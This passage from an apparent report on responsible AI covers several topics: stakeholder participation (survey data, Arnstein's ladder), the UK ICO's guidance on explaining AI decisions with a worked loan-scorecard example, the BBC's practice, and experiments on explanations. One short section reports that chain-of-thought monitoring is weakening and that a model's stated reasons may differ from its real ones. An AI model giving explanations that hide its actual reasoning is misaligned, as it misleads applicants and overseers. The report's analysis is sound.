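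Kallina and colleagues also conclude that whether developers involved a group was independent of whether their system affected it. They base this on tests that found no significant difference, but with so few cases, the tests could easily have missed a real one. Respondents who expected an effect on the public were almost four times as likely to involve the public as those who didn't (8% against 2%), but that comparison is based on only five people. The data support the simpler claim that developers rarely involve these groups, whether or not their systems affect them.

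Respondents gave mostly commercial reasons for involving stakeholders. They could choose several reasons, and 58% chose understanding stakeholders' needs, 48% chose better usability, and 41% chose a better fit with customers' expectations. Only 14% chose increasing public trust, and 11% chose giving agency to the people their system affected. Respondents who chose these last two reasons tended to rank them low.

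Stakeholder involvement also came late. The most common methods with outsiders were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which can happen only after the team has built something. In a prototype test, a recruiter can point out that the CV tool hides the applicant's cover letter, and the team can fix that in a day. But it is too late for her to question whether the tool should imitate past recruiters at all, because the team has already built a model that does.

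Nearly all interviewees said that their own managers, or a customer's, had set the purpose, which may explain why it is so rarely open to discussion. None described working it out with future users or affected non-users, though three had involved outsiders to check whether it was worth pursuing.

Eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell it. Seven thought the findings might contradict what managers or colleagues personally believed the system should do. One technical employee of a large software company had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but his managers cared only about bad publicity. He also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half of the interviewees said the hardest part of involving stakeholders was persuading colleagues to act on the results.

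User researchers and people responsible for ethics are best placed to argue for wider stakeholder involvement, but they rarely decide who is involved. When asked who decided which stakeholders to involve, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics, and 9% a user researcher.

Kallina and colleagues compare current practice with the guidance and judge that it contributes very little to shared power or public trust and only slightly to public scrutiny. They rate its contribution to understanding context and anticipating risk as medium, but only for commercially important groups. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, though the survey figures fit them well.

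### How far the survey can be trusted

Of the 130 respondents, 99 came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers searched for related skills, such as coding and interface design, and added screening questions. The other 31 came through the researchers' online networks. Most respondents were men (82%) and lived in Europe (84%), and 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less. The ten interviewees were survey respondents who had volunteered for further research. Nine were men, and six lived in the United Kingdom.

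The invitations mentioned stakeholder involvement, so they probably attracted people with an interest in it, and Kallina and colleagues reasonably infer that practice elsewhere may be even weaker. The survey could also understate involvement, because almost half of the respondents had technical roles and a junior engineer may not know whom the policy department met. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between 62% for users and 14% for affected non-users is large enough that a different sample would probably show it too.

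Kallina and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Groves and colleagues that had similar findings. Its participants, selected for their positive attitude, knew how to involve the public but rarely reported that their employers did so. They often blamed the time and money required.

### A ladder of participation

Involvement can mean a questionnaire or a veto, and urban planners faced the same ambiguity in the 1960s, when American federal programmes required poor residents to participate in rebuilding their neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted the practices that went by that name into eight rungs, according to how much power citizens had over the result. She had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for one of these programmes, Model Cities. Applied to the CV tool, her ladder might look like this:

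| Rung | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens have full managerial power | A jobseekers' association runs the tool |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the decision-making seats | The association has a majority on the board that approves releases |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate with those in power and share decisions | The company and the association must agree on the conditions for release |
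| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, but others keep the right to decide | Two applicants sit on a board with ten managers |
| 4. Consultation | Citizens give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | The company surveys applicants |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | A notice explains that software ranks CVs |
| 2. Therapy | Organisers try to "cure" the participants instead of the problem | Rejected applicants get a course on writing CVs that software likes |
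| 1. Manipulation | Organisers use a committee to win support | An applicants' panel appears in the company's advertising but never discusses the tool |

Arnstein calls the two lowest rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Most of the involvement in the survey reached consultation at best. Academic projects do little better. Kallina and colleagues cite research that placed AI projects from the literature on the ladder and found that participants usually had little power over a system's objectives. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advised the city on behalf of people on benefits, would belong on the fifth rung as long as officials could overrule it.

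Arnstein deliberately kept the ladder simple. She points out that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. Her examples also show that the outcome depends on more than the rung. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials called a large meeting to consult residents on a proposal the officials had already written. They ran the meeting themselves and asked for a show of hands on each part, such as who was in favour of a health clinic. Hardly anyone could sensibly vote against a clinic, and residents had no chance to suggest alternatives.

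Consultation in Denver went much better. The planners believed that local shopkeepers were overcharging poor residents and that the residents therefore needed lessons in how to shop. The residents replied that the shopkeepers also sold on credit, gave advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents together replaced the lessons with a plan for new credit institutions. The residents had no veto, but they were able to share what they knew before the planners had committed themselves.

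A higher rung isn't always better, either. Job applicants have a strong claim to a say in whether software may reject them without a recruiter reading their CV, but little reason to vote on how the company encrypts its database. Arnstein was also writing about public programmes, and private companies may not owe people a say in the same way that those programmes owe citizens one. Still, she expected big business to be among the next institutions to face demands for participation.

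### Procedures on offer to designers

A developer who wants to do more than test prototypes can choose from several published procedures. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, offers one of the most detailed in a series of workbooks for civil servants. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One*, divide the engagement process into three steps:

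1. **Analyse the project and its stakeholders.** The team describes the system, its setting and its data. It lists the people the system may affect, paying attention to legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, and to other sources of vulnerability. It considers how the system could affect values such as dignity and wellbeing. Finally, it judges how strong each group's interests are, how much influence the group has and how urgent its claims are.
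2. **Reflect on the team's own position.** Members compare their backgrounds with those of the people affected and ask what they are likely to overlook. A team of well-paid graduates working on benefits software might notice that none of them has ever claimed benefits.
3. **Set an objective and choose methods.** The team decides whether to inform people, consult them, work with them as partners or empower them to decide. Higher risks and bigger gaps in the team's experience call for more involvement. The team then picks methods that suit the participants and the budget, and considers whether people need childcare, transport or payment to take part.

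The results go into a report, which the team uses in a stakeholder impact assessment. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) describes three points at which the team carries out this assessment. During design, the team asks whether AI is the right solution and whether the project is ethically permissible. After testing the model, it checks whether its first answers still hold and sets dates for later reviews. After release, it compares the predictions with what happened. Each time, it also reconsiders whom to involve and how.

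The workbook gives the example of a city that wants AI to plan its bus routes and timetables. For a partnership, the city holds focus groups in which residents help choose the issues to examine. To empower residents, it recruits a citizens' jury, a small group that reflects the local population and usually deliberates for two to seven days. The jurors gather evidence and draft a roadmap for the system. But the workbook doesn't specify whether the city has to follow the roadmap. If officials can ignore it, the jury is on the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, even though the workbook classes it as empowerment.

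The first round of the process also takes place inside the organisation, using existing documents and desk research. This is practical, since a team can't invite people before it has worked out who they are, but the team then makes the first list of stakeholders, estimates the risk and sets the level of involvement without hearing from anyone outside. Leslie and colleagues warn that engagement can become cosmetic, and they ask teams to record why they chose their level of involvement. They also accept that money and deadlines may force a team to settle for less engagement. The Ministry of Justice helped test the workshop activities, which is useful evidence about the training material but doesn't show that the process leads to better systems.

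The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, pays more attention to what happens after the meetings. Its framework rests on a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and visible impact, as BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* summarises it. In ECNL's *Framework Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), organisers deal with people's worries about barriers to taking part, then decide when to engage, whom to engage and by what methods. Five further phases concern the impact:

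- setting up support within the organisation early
- analysing the findings and evaluating possible responses
- communicating with participants about the impact
- reflecting and acting on what they said
- evaluating the whole exercise

Seeking internal support at the start makes sense because the interviews showed that employees had collected stakeholders' views but couldn't get colleagues to act on them. An organisation that completed the final phase would also produce a kind of evidence that is still scarce.

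BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, recommends ECNL's framework to firms that develop or use generative AI, but notes that the large number of potential stakeholders is a difficulty. Developers face the same difficulty when they apply IEEE 7000 to a general-purpose model.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, propose the most ambitious procedure. Citizens, specialists and developers make decisions together through the entire life of a system:

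| Phase | What they do together |
|---|---|
| Co-framing | Define the problem, list the first risks and plan who will participate |
| Co-design | Choose data sources, types of model and ideas for the interface |
| Co-implementation | Build the system, with citizens reviewing data summaries and error reports along the way |
| Co-deployment | Test the system with citizens, assign responsibility for new harms and give people a way to contest results |
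| Co-maintenance | Audit the system regularly, with citizens' assemblies able to recommend changes, suspension or closure |

Co-framing addresses the main weakness the survey found, because citizens can change the definition of the problem before anyone writes code. Mushkani and colleagues also want communities to have veto rights. However, their account of the phases doesn't explain who would hold the veto or when they could use it, and in the last phase the citizens' assemblies only make recommendations. A company that wanted to adopt the procedure would first have to settle these points, which it would expect to be the most difficult.

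The proposal draws on 76 publications and on four three-hour workshops in Montréal in early 2024. Twenty people took part: nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil society advocates. No lay citizens attended, although the proposed procedure is meant to share power with them. The participants thought such involvement was feasible with ordinary resources if everyone's role was clear from the start. One added that monthly meetings would continue only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

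Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Mushkani and colleagues state that the lifecycle remains conceptual and that its feasibility, cost and effects are untested, although one passage describes community feedback that led a team to collect more data, as if a project had already used the method. Researchers could test it fairly by giving two similar projects the same budget, having one follow the five phases and the other consult users in the usual way, and asking outsiders to compare the harms that each project identified and prevented.

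### The argument over participation without power

Arnstein thought that participation without a redistribution of power was "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and worse than useless, because it let those in charge claim to have considered every side. Park, who leads inclusive research at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, raises a similar concern about AI in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for More Inclusive AI*. She warns that when nobody involved is there to argue for social equity, engagement can become "ethics-washing" that makes a harmful product seem to benefit the public. The interviewee who felt pressure to bring back the right answers described how this could happen without anyone lying, since the company would in fact have spoken to stakeholders.

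Consultation also burdens the people who take part. The Partnership on AI notes that marginalised communities have long been asked to give their time and labour for nothing, and argues that extractive engagement can deepen the inequality that well-meaning developers hope to reduce. In one of Arnstein's examples, a woman who seemed tired of questionnaires said the surveyor earned three dollars an hour while her own washing didn't get done.

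Even honest answers can mislead if people don't know what they could ask for. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists because they assumed that only a modest request had a chance. Nobody had told them that free health insurance might also be possible. Similarly, applicants who are asked to comment on the wording of a notice about CV-ranking software will probably comment on the wording, so the company shouldn't conclude that they are happy for software to rank them.

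There is a good case for limited consultation. Denver's residents corrected a serious mistake without having any formal power. Kallina and colleagues criticize current practice but still think it helps companies understand context and anticipate risks for their users. Most firms also have little money for more. The Partnership on AI says practitioners need training, funding and time to involve communities properly, and participants in the study by Groves and colleagues said employers were reluctant to pay. If guidance dismisses any consultation that doesn't give stakeholders a veto, a small company may well skip the few interviews it could have afforded. Park doesn't think the limits of engagement are a reason to give up on it, and wants the field to define more clearly what involving excluded communities requires.

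Decision rights also raise difficulties. Somebody has to choose who represents millions of job applicants who have never met. Arnstein acknowledges that it is hard to organise a representative and accountable citizens' group where people are poor and distrustful. A veto could also make it unclear who is responsible for harm. If a community panel blocked an update and the old version then harmed someone, the company might be legally liable for a decision it had opposed. Mushkani and colleagues mention this tension between vetoes and an organisation's accountability but haven't examined it in practice.

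Much of the disagreement over whether stakeholders need formal power comes down to whether their interests conflict with the company's. When patients report that an appointment assistant misunderstands "chest pain", the clinics want to fix the fault as much as the patients do, so consulting patients is enough. When applicants object to being ranked by software that saves the company two salaries, the company has a reason to ignore them, and more interviews won't change that. Formal power matters most when interests conflict, which is also when companies are least likely to offer it. Timing matters in both cases, because an informal conversation while the system's purpose is still undecided gives stakeholders more influence than a veto over the colour of a button.

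A company that won't share decision-making power can still make its consultation harder to misuse. Before inviting anyone, it can publish which decisions are open and which it has already made. It can pay participants for their time. Afterwards, it can publish their main objections and its answers, with its reasons for any objections it rejected. The consultation would still be on the fourth or fifth rung, but outsiders could see whether it had changed anything.

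Few companies are likely to do this unprompted, so Kallina and colleagues propose a legally required impact assessment at the start of a project, in which the developer would have to report how it agreed on the system's purpose with affected communities. They also want clearer terms, so that a company can't present a meeting with experts as public participation. Under their definitions, the testing of Microsoft's Copilot Health by clinicians would count as "expert involvement", while "participatory development" would require affected non-users and communities at risk to take part.

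Their survey offers some evidence that legal pressure leads companies to involve stakeholders. Only 28% of respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, but those who did ranked them second in importance among their reasons. Ten of 58 respondents who worked on systems for regulated industries had involved affected non-users, compared with three of 62 in other industries. That difference could be due to chance, because it did not remain significant after the researchers corrected for making 15 such comparisons. Respondents in regulated industries were also more likely to have involved their companies' own lawyers (59%, against 29% elsewhere), and this difference remained significant after the correction.

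## Explaining decisions: the UK guidance and the BBC's experience

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked members of the public how much they valued explanations of AI decisions before it advised organisations on providing them. Kallina and colleagues found that companies rarely do this. An independent review had recommended in 2017 that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI decisions, and the government gave them the task in 2018. The ICO, working with the Institute, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in May 2020. Writing for the ICO, Hackston (2021) argued in *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* that AI would bring its expected economic benefits only if people trusted organisations to use their information fairly.

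### What the citizens' juries preferred

In February 2019, two citizens' juries met for five days each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers chose 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants. They matched the jurors to the population of England by age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and how comfortable people felt about fully automated decisions. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses.

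The jurors heard expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and then discussed whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. They considered this question for four uses of AI: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, selecting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that depended on the risk of reoffending. For each use, they voted for one of three systems: an expert system, which follows rules that people have written; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; or deep learning, which uses a large neural network.

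| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expert system | Below a human expert | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: random forest | Equal to a human expert | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: deep learning | Above a human expert | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy, because a correct diagnosis saves lives and a failed transplant wastes a kidney someone else could have had. One group in Coventry compared the kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls came up. A stroke patient can likewise do little with an account of how software read the scan. In the other two cases, most jurors were willing to give up some accuracy for an explanation. They thought that reasons help people improve their future prospects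 and help others find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant, for example, can use a reason in her next application.

Despite the medical votes, some jurors thought it important for patients to receive explanations. When jurors rated explanations separately, 10 of the 36 thought it very or fairly important for a stroke patient to receive one, and 13 thought so for a kidney patient, compared with 24 for recruitment and 26 for criminal justice.

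The recruitment result is less certain than the total suggests, because the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to create a clear choice, and these didn't necessarily match the performance of real systems. So the juries show what people would prefer if they had to choose, but a developer still has to find out whether the choice is necessary. The exercise was no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder, since the jurors only advised the ICO, which made the decisions. But the jurors met before the ICO wrote the guidance, so their views could still affect it.

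In an interim report on the juries and discussions with industry, the ICO (2019) also pointed to organisational needs, including board support and a standard way to assign responsibility for explanations.

### Six kinds of explanation

The guidance distinguishes six kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What the person learns |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in accessible, non-technical language |
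| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review |
| Data | Which data went into the decision and how the organisation used them |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to keep decisions unbiased, and whether it treated this person equitably |
| Safety and performance | What it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust |
| Impact | How it considered and monitors the effects on the person and on society |

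An organisation can give these explanations about its process, such as how it tested the system, or about the outcome in a particular case. Much of the process information counts as transparency rather than explainability.

Five factors affect what people need from an explanation and how to present it: the field of work, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. The juries' votes support the ICO's attention to context, since the same people wanted quite different things when the decision concerned a stroke than when it concerned a job application.

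### Six tasks for developers

The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* puts the practical work in order, although it accepts that teams may repeat tasks or do several at once. For a bank that wants software to decide on small loans, the tasks might go like this:

1. **Select priority explanations.** The bank considers the setting and the possible effects on applicants, then lists the kinds of explanation they will need most. These will usually include rationale and responsibility. It records its reasons and keeps the other kinds available.
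2. **Collect and prepare data with explanations in mind.** The team records where its training data came from, how good they are and who handled them. It also checks that they represent the people who will apply.
3. **Build the system so that the team can extract explanations.** It chooses a model that is interpretable enough for the use and its impact. If it picks one that nobody can read directly, it checks that the additional explanation methods describe the model's behaviour accurately.
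4. **Translate the results into reasons.** Most such models find correlations, so someone has to check that a correlation makes sense in the case at hand before presenting it as a reason.
5. **Prepare the staff who will use the system.** Loan officers learn its limits, and how to avoid both trusting it too much and dismissing it too readily.
6. **Build and present the explanation.** The bank puts the most important information first, makes the rest easy to reach, and lets people discuss the decision with a competent member of staff.

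This is more specific than NIST's single subcategory on explanation, and it is clearly meant to help the refused applicant as well as the operator. The ICO also holds a bank primarily responsible for ensuring that it can explain the decisions, even if it buys its software from another company.

The first task is weaker on stakeholder involvement. The ICO tells teams to speak to colleagues, but to customers only "if possible". A busy team could therefore choose its priorities from the list of six without consulting any applicants. The AI Standards Hub provides a workbook with discussion questions and a case study, which could help a team practise the tasks but can't replace meeting the people affected by the team's decisions.

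### The guidance in 2026

The guidance was never binding. The ICO describes it in *The basics of explaining AI* as good practice and states that it is not a statutory code. It is under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed UK data protection law, but *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO listed it among the existing guidance on which its work on AI agents builds.

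A code with more legal force should follow. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) explains that regulations in effect since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare one on AI and automated decision-making. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when it enforces the law. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the code as forthcoming.

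Until then, organisations also have the ICO's new draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which the law firm Slaughter and May calls relatively dense. It defines automated decisions as those that have a legal or similarly significant effect and involve no meaningful human participation, whereas the 2020 guidance also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. According to Arnold & Porter, the draft expects an active review before a decision takes effect, so a bank can't escape the rules by having an officer click "confirm" on every refusal. The six kinds and six tasks in the 2020 guidance remain useful to a developer in 2026, but the bank's lawyers should check its legal passages against current law.

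### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

In the third task, the bank has to choose between an interpretable model and a more complex one with a post-hoc explanation. Scorecards and short decision trees are interpretable. So is the explainable boosting machine, which Amsterdam used for its welfare system.

If the bank uses a large neural network instead, it can explain a decision with a common post-hoc method. Software makes thousands of altered copies of the application, some with a little more income and others with a little less debt. It runs the copies through the network, records how the scores change, and fits a simple formula to the results. It then presents the formula's largest terms as the reasons for the decision.

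The formula describes the network's behaviour only for applications similar to this one. It can also be wrong, for instance if some of the altered copies combine an income and a debt that no real customer would have. The bank can check for this by changing the supposedly decisive factor and running the application through the network again. If the score barely changes, the explanation is false. Repeating the check on several hundred old applications would show how often the explanations are wrong, which the bank should know before it puts them in letters to customers.

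An interpretable model avoids this problem, but it can still be hard to understand. A decision tree with 400 branches is too big to follow in practice, and a scorecard full of banking jargon means little to most applicants.

The juries had to assume that systems that explain their decisions better are less accurate. But with data that fit neatly into a table, such as loan records, a simple model often performs nearly as well as a complex one. The bank should build both and measure the difference. If the complex model prevents only two more defaults in 10,000 loans, it will be hard to justify to customers who can't find out why they were refused.

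### A loan refusal in numbers

Suppose the bank uses a scorecard and approves applications that reach 540 points. Everyone starts with 500. The scorecard adds 3 points for every £1,000 of annual income and 5 for every year in the current job. It subtracts 5 points for every £1,000 of existing debt and 20 for every payment missed in the past twelve months.

An applicant earns £30,000, has been in her job for four years, owes £12,000 and has missed two payments. The table shows her score in two ways. The first column of points starts from the scorecard's own starting score. The second starts from the score of a typical applicant, who earns £35,000, has also been in their job for four years, owes £8,000 and hasn't missed a payment.

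| | Points from the scorecard's start | Points compared with a typical applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 500 | 585 |
| Income | +90 | −15 |
| Time in job | +20 | 0 |
| Debt | −60 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −40 |
| **Her score** | **510** | **510** |

Both columns are correct and end 30 points short of the threshold, but they suggest different reasons for the refusal. In the first, debt lowered her score the most and income raised it. In the second, missed payments lowered her score the most, and income lowered it too. Post-hoc methods often start from an average or typical case, so two correct explanations of one decision can give different main reasons. The bank should tell her what it is comparing her with. If she wants to know why she was refused when most people are approved, the comparison with a typical applicant is probably more useful.

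She may care more about what would change the result. In money terms, the smallest change to a single factor is repaying £6,000 of her debt, which would bring her to exactly 540. Earning £10,000 more would do the same. But someone who needs a loan probably doesn't have £6,000 to spare. She could instead repay £2,000, which adds 10 points, and wait until one missed payment is more than a year old, which adds the other 20. Which change is "smallest" depends on what is easy for her. The bank also shouldn't promise that any of these changes will get her the loan, because it might raise the threshold before she applies again.

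These figures provide most of a rationale explanation, although they don't show why the bank chose 540 or made a missed payment cost as much as £4,000 of debt. They cover the other five kinds poorly or not at all:

- **Data.** The applicant can see which facts counted, but not where the bank got them. If both missed payments belong to a previous tenant at her address, her correct score is 550 and the bank should have approved the loan. She needs to know the source to get the record corrected.
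- **Responsibility.** The numbers don't give her the name of anyone who can review the decision.
- **Fairness.** She can't tell how the bank treated others in a similar position, which the ICO's *Consider how to build and present your explanation* gives as an example of information about an outcome. The points for time in a job might disadvantage women who have changed employers after having children, and her own score wouldn't reveal it.
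- **Safety and performance.** She doesn't learn how many people with 510 points would have repaid their loans.
- **Impact.** The score gives no indication of whether the bank has considered what happens to people it refuses, some of whom may turn to a more expensive lender.

To supply this information, the bank must have collected it during the earlier tasks. The law may require much less. As van der Veer and colleagues note, lenders in the United States must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and a short list of factors from the table might meet that duty. The EU AI Act also includes a right to an explanation for certain decisions.

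### Starting from users' questions

A regulator's list can tell a bank what to have ready, but not what its customers will ask. Liao and colleagues, who worked at IBM, approached the problem from the other direction. For *Questioning the AI*, published in 2020, they interviewed 20 designers of AI products and compiled a bank of questions that users ask, such as why the system gave this result and not another, what would happen if a detail changed, and how often the system is wrong. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), they turned this into a method with four steps:

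1. The team asks users what they want to know about the system, and why.
2. It groups the questions and decides which matter most.
3. Designers and data scientists match each group to a technical method that can answer it.
4. They design the explanation, try it out with users and revise it.

An applicant at the bank might ask what she has to change. The answer is the smallest feasible change, which she would have to work out for herself from a chart of contributions. A loan officer might ask whether the scorecard is reliable for self-employed people. He needs error rates for that group, which neither a chart nor a list of changes would give him. A team that started with whatever its explanation software could produce might well give both of them the same chart.

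The method fits well into the ICO's first task, where it would replace guesses about priorities with evidence. Its weakness is that the bank can take "users" to mean only the loan officers, so it has to decide to invite applicants too, including people it has refused. Liao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a system that predicts adverse events in health care. Their demonstration shows that a team can follow the steps, but not that the resulting explanations are better than others.

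### How the BBC's teams interpreted the principles

The BBC is a detailed example of what happens to principles about explanation inside a large organisation. For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 BBC staff between September and December 2023 and held a workshop with six participants. The interviewees included six user-experience designers, five data scientists, four specialists in responsible AI and three editorial leads. They mostly discussed recommender systems, which suggest programmes on services such as iPlayer. At the time, the BBC had told staff not to use tools like ChatGPT for work, so the study doesn't cover generative AI.

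The BBC already had written principles for machine learning that included transparency, but its teams understood them differently. Editorial staff wanted recommendations to follow the BBC's journalistic standards. Data scientists thought about where data came from and how to improve their algorithms, and kept "decision logs" that helped them agree on choices with editors. Designers worked on the wording and accessibility of messages to the audience, such as a "Why you're seeing this" label beside a recommendation. Lawyers looked for documentation and legal compliance, and had to help when a large technology company refused to disclose how its tool worked.

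An editorial lead described a recommender that had suggested a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a serious documentary on eating disorders. A label accurately explaining the recommendation would have made this worse, because a possibly vulnerable viewer would have learned that the BBC was suggesting the liposuction programme on the basis of the documentary. An editor could use the explanation to spot the problem, but the BBC would still need a rule to prevent such pairings.

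Cools found several reasons why the principles became practice unevenly:

- **Ownership was unclear.** Interviewees variously named Editorial Policy, the legal department and the responsible AI team as the people in charge. Others thought everyone was, which one of them said meant that nobody was.
- **Explanation came late.** A responsible AI specialist said some colleagues hadn't thought about it until they reached the prototype stage.
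- **The audience came before colleagues.** Staff felt that the BBC put more effort into openness towards the public, who pay for it, than into explaining its AI internally.
- **Too much information could be as unhelpful as too little.** One designer was working on four levels of disclosure, from basic facts for everyone to raw data for specialists.

The four levels resemble the ICO's advice to put the most important information first. The companies in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's article had the same problem of unclear ownership, which is striking in an organisation with written principles, specialist staff and a public mission. The decision logs show that useful records can exist even when nobody has overall responsibility.

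In January 2024 the BBC introduced a governance framework for all its uses of AI. Interviewees described working groups and committees that review particular uses, a questionnaire for staff to fill in, and mandatory training. They hoped the framework would combine the many separate approvals and clarify who was responsible for what. Cools recommends it as a model for other organisations, which is premature because the interviews ended before it came into effect. A simple test of whether it worked would be to ask the same 22 interviewees who is now responsible for explanations.

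The study has other limits. Cools worked from within the BBC's own responsible innovation team, which made access easier but may have affected whom he met. None of the interviewees was a senior leader, so the article's account of what leaders wanted comes from other staff. The study also included no audience members, although two data scientists were confident that viewers want the content and aren't interested in explanations.

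Later research gives some reason to doubt this. *Transparency is more than a label* (Cools, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) found that news audiences preferred AI disclosures they could easily notice, such as logos or watermarks in contrasting colours. Both findings may hold, since people could well want to know that software wrote a news story and still not care why iPlayer suggested a comedy. The Financial Times has also had to work out what to disclose. Lohn and Simon (2025) interviewed 12 of its senior managers and describe its approach as a mixture of policy, process and practice. Lohn works for the newspaper, so this is also partly an inside view.

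### Whether explanations help people

The jurors and the BBC's staff gave their opinions of explanations, but people may use explanations quite differently from how they expect to. The need for explanations is clearest in medicine. The MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, reports that clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments have little confidence in recommendations from opaque systems, and warns that not understanding a tool's logic can lead to indecision or misplaced trust. This suggests that an explanation should help doctors both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Experiments, mostly outside medicine, show that explanations often do only one of these.

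*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reported experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see the model's factors and how much weight each had, while others saw only its predictions. Participants who could see a model with few factors were better at anticipating its predictions. But those who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

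More recent studies of language models found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model added an explanation, participants relied more on its answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. Explanations worded to reflect the model's actual confidence helped people judge its answers better.

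Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to solve mazes with a simulated AI. People were less likely to accept wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze themselves. This would also explain why sources helped in Kim's experiment, since readers can check a source directly, unlike a model's reasoning.

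An applicant who sees "two missed payments" can check the claim from memory. The loan officer can't check whether 20 points per missed payment is right, however clearly the screen displays it, and might trust the scorecard more just because he can read it. This is an inference, since these experiments studied people who used a model's advice, not people whose loans it had refused. A bank could test it by planting errors in practice files and counting the errors that applicants and officers find with and without the explanation.

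### What to offer with a language model

A language model can produce a fluent explanation of almost any answer, and many models write out their reasoning before they respond. Neither the explanation nor the written reasoning is a complete account of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that improvements in a model's basic training also improve its ability to reason without writing the steps down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

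If the bank asked a language model to decide on loans and explain each refusal, the letter might cite missed payments when the model had refused the loan because of something else in the application. The bank could still truthfully tell applicants which documents the model received, how often its decisions were right in tests on similar applications, and who can reconsider the case, since none of this depends on the model's explanation. It could also change one detail, run the application several times and report whether the decision changed, provided it describes this as a test result and not as the model's reason.

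For a decision as important as a loan, it is better to let the scorecard decide and use the language model only to turn the points into a letter that the applicant can understand. Ordinary software can then compare every figure in the letter with the scorecard and hold back any letter that doesn't match.

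## The EU AI Act in a ten-person start-up

Loan applicants will soon have a legal right to an explanation when a European bank uses AI to assess their application and rejects it. That right grew out of voluntary principles in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by 52 experts appointed by the European Commission. The seven requirements were human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability. Transparency included explainability, and the requirement on diversity and fairness included stakeholder participation.

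In July 2020 the group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire that teams use to check their own systems. Its questions include whether the team explains the system's decisions to users and whether it surveys users to find out if they understand. In this report's terms, the guidelines are a framework and ALTAI is a tool. No company had to use either, or show anyone its answers.

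The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes many of the same ideas compulsory for some systems. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, requires certain disclosures from makers of chatbots and generated content, and leaves most other AI alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit and public benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a CV ranker to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

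### Explanation became a right, participation stayed optional

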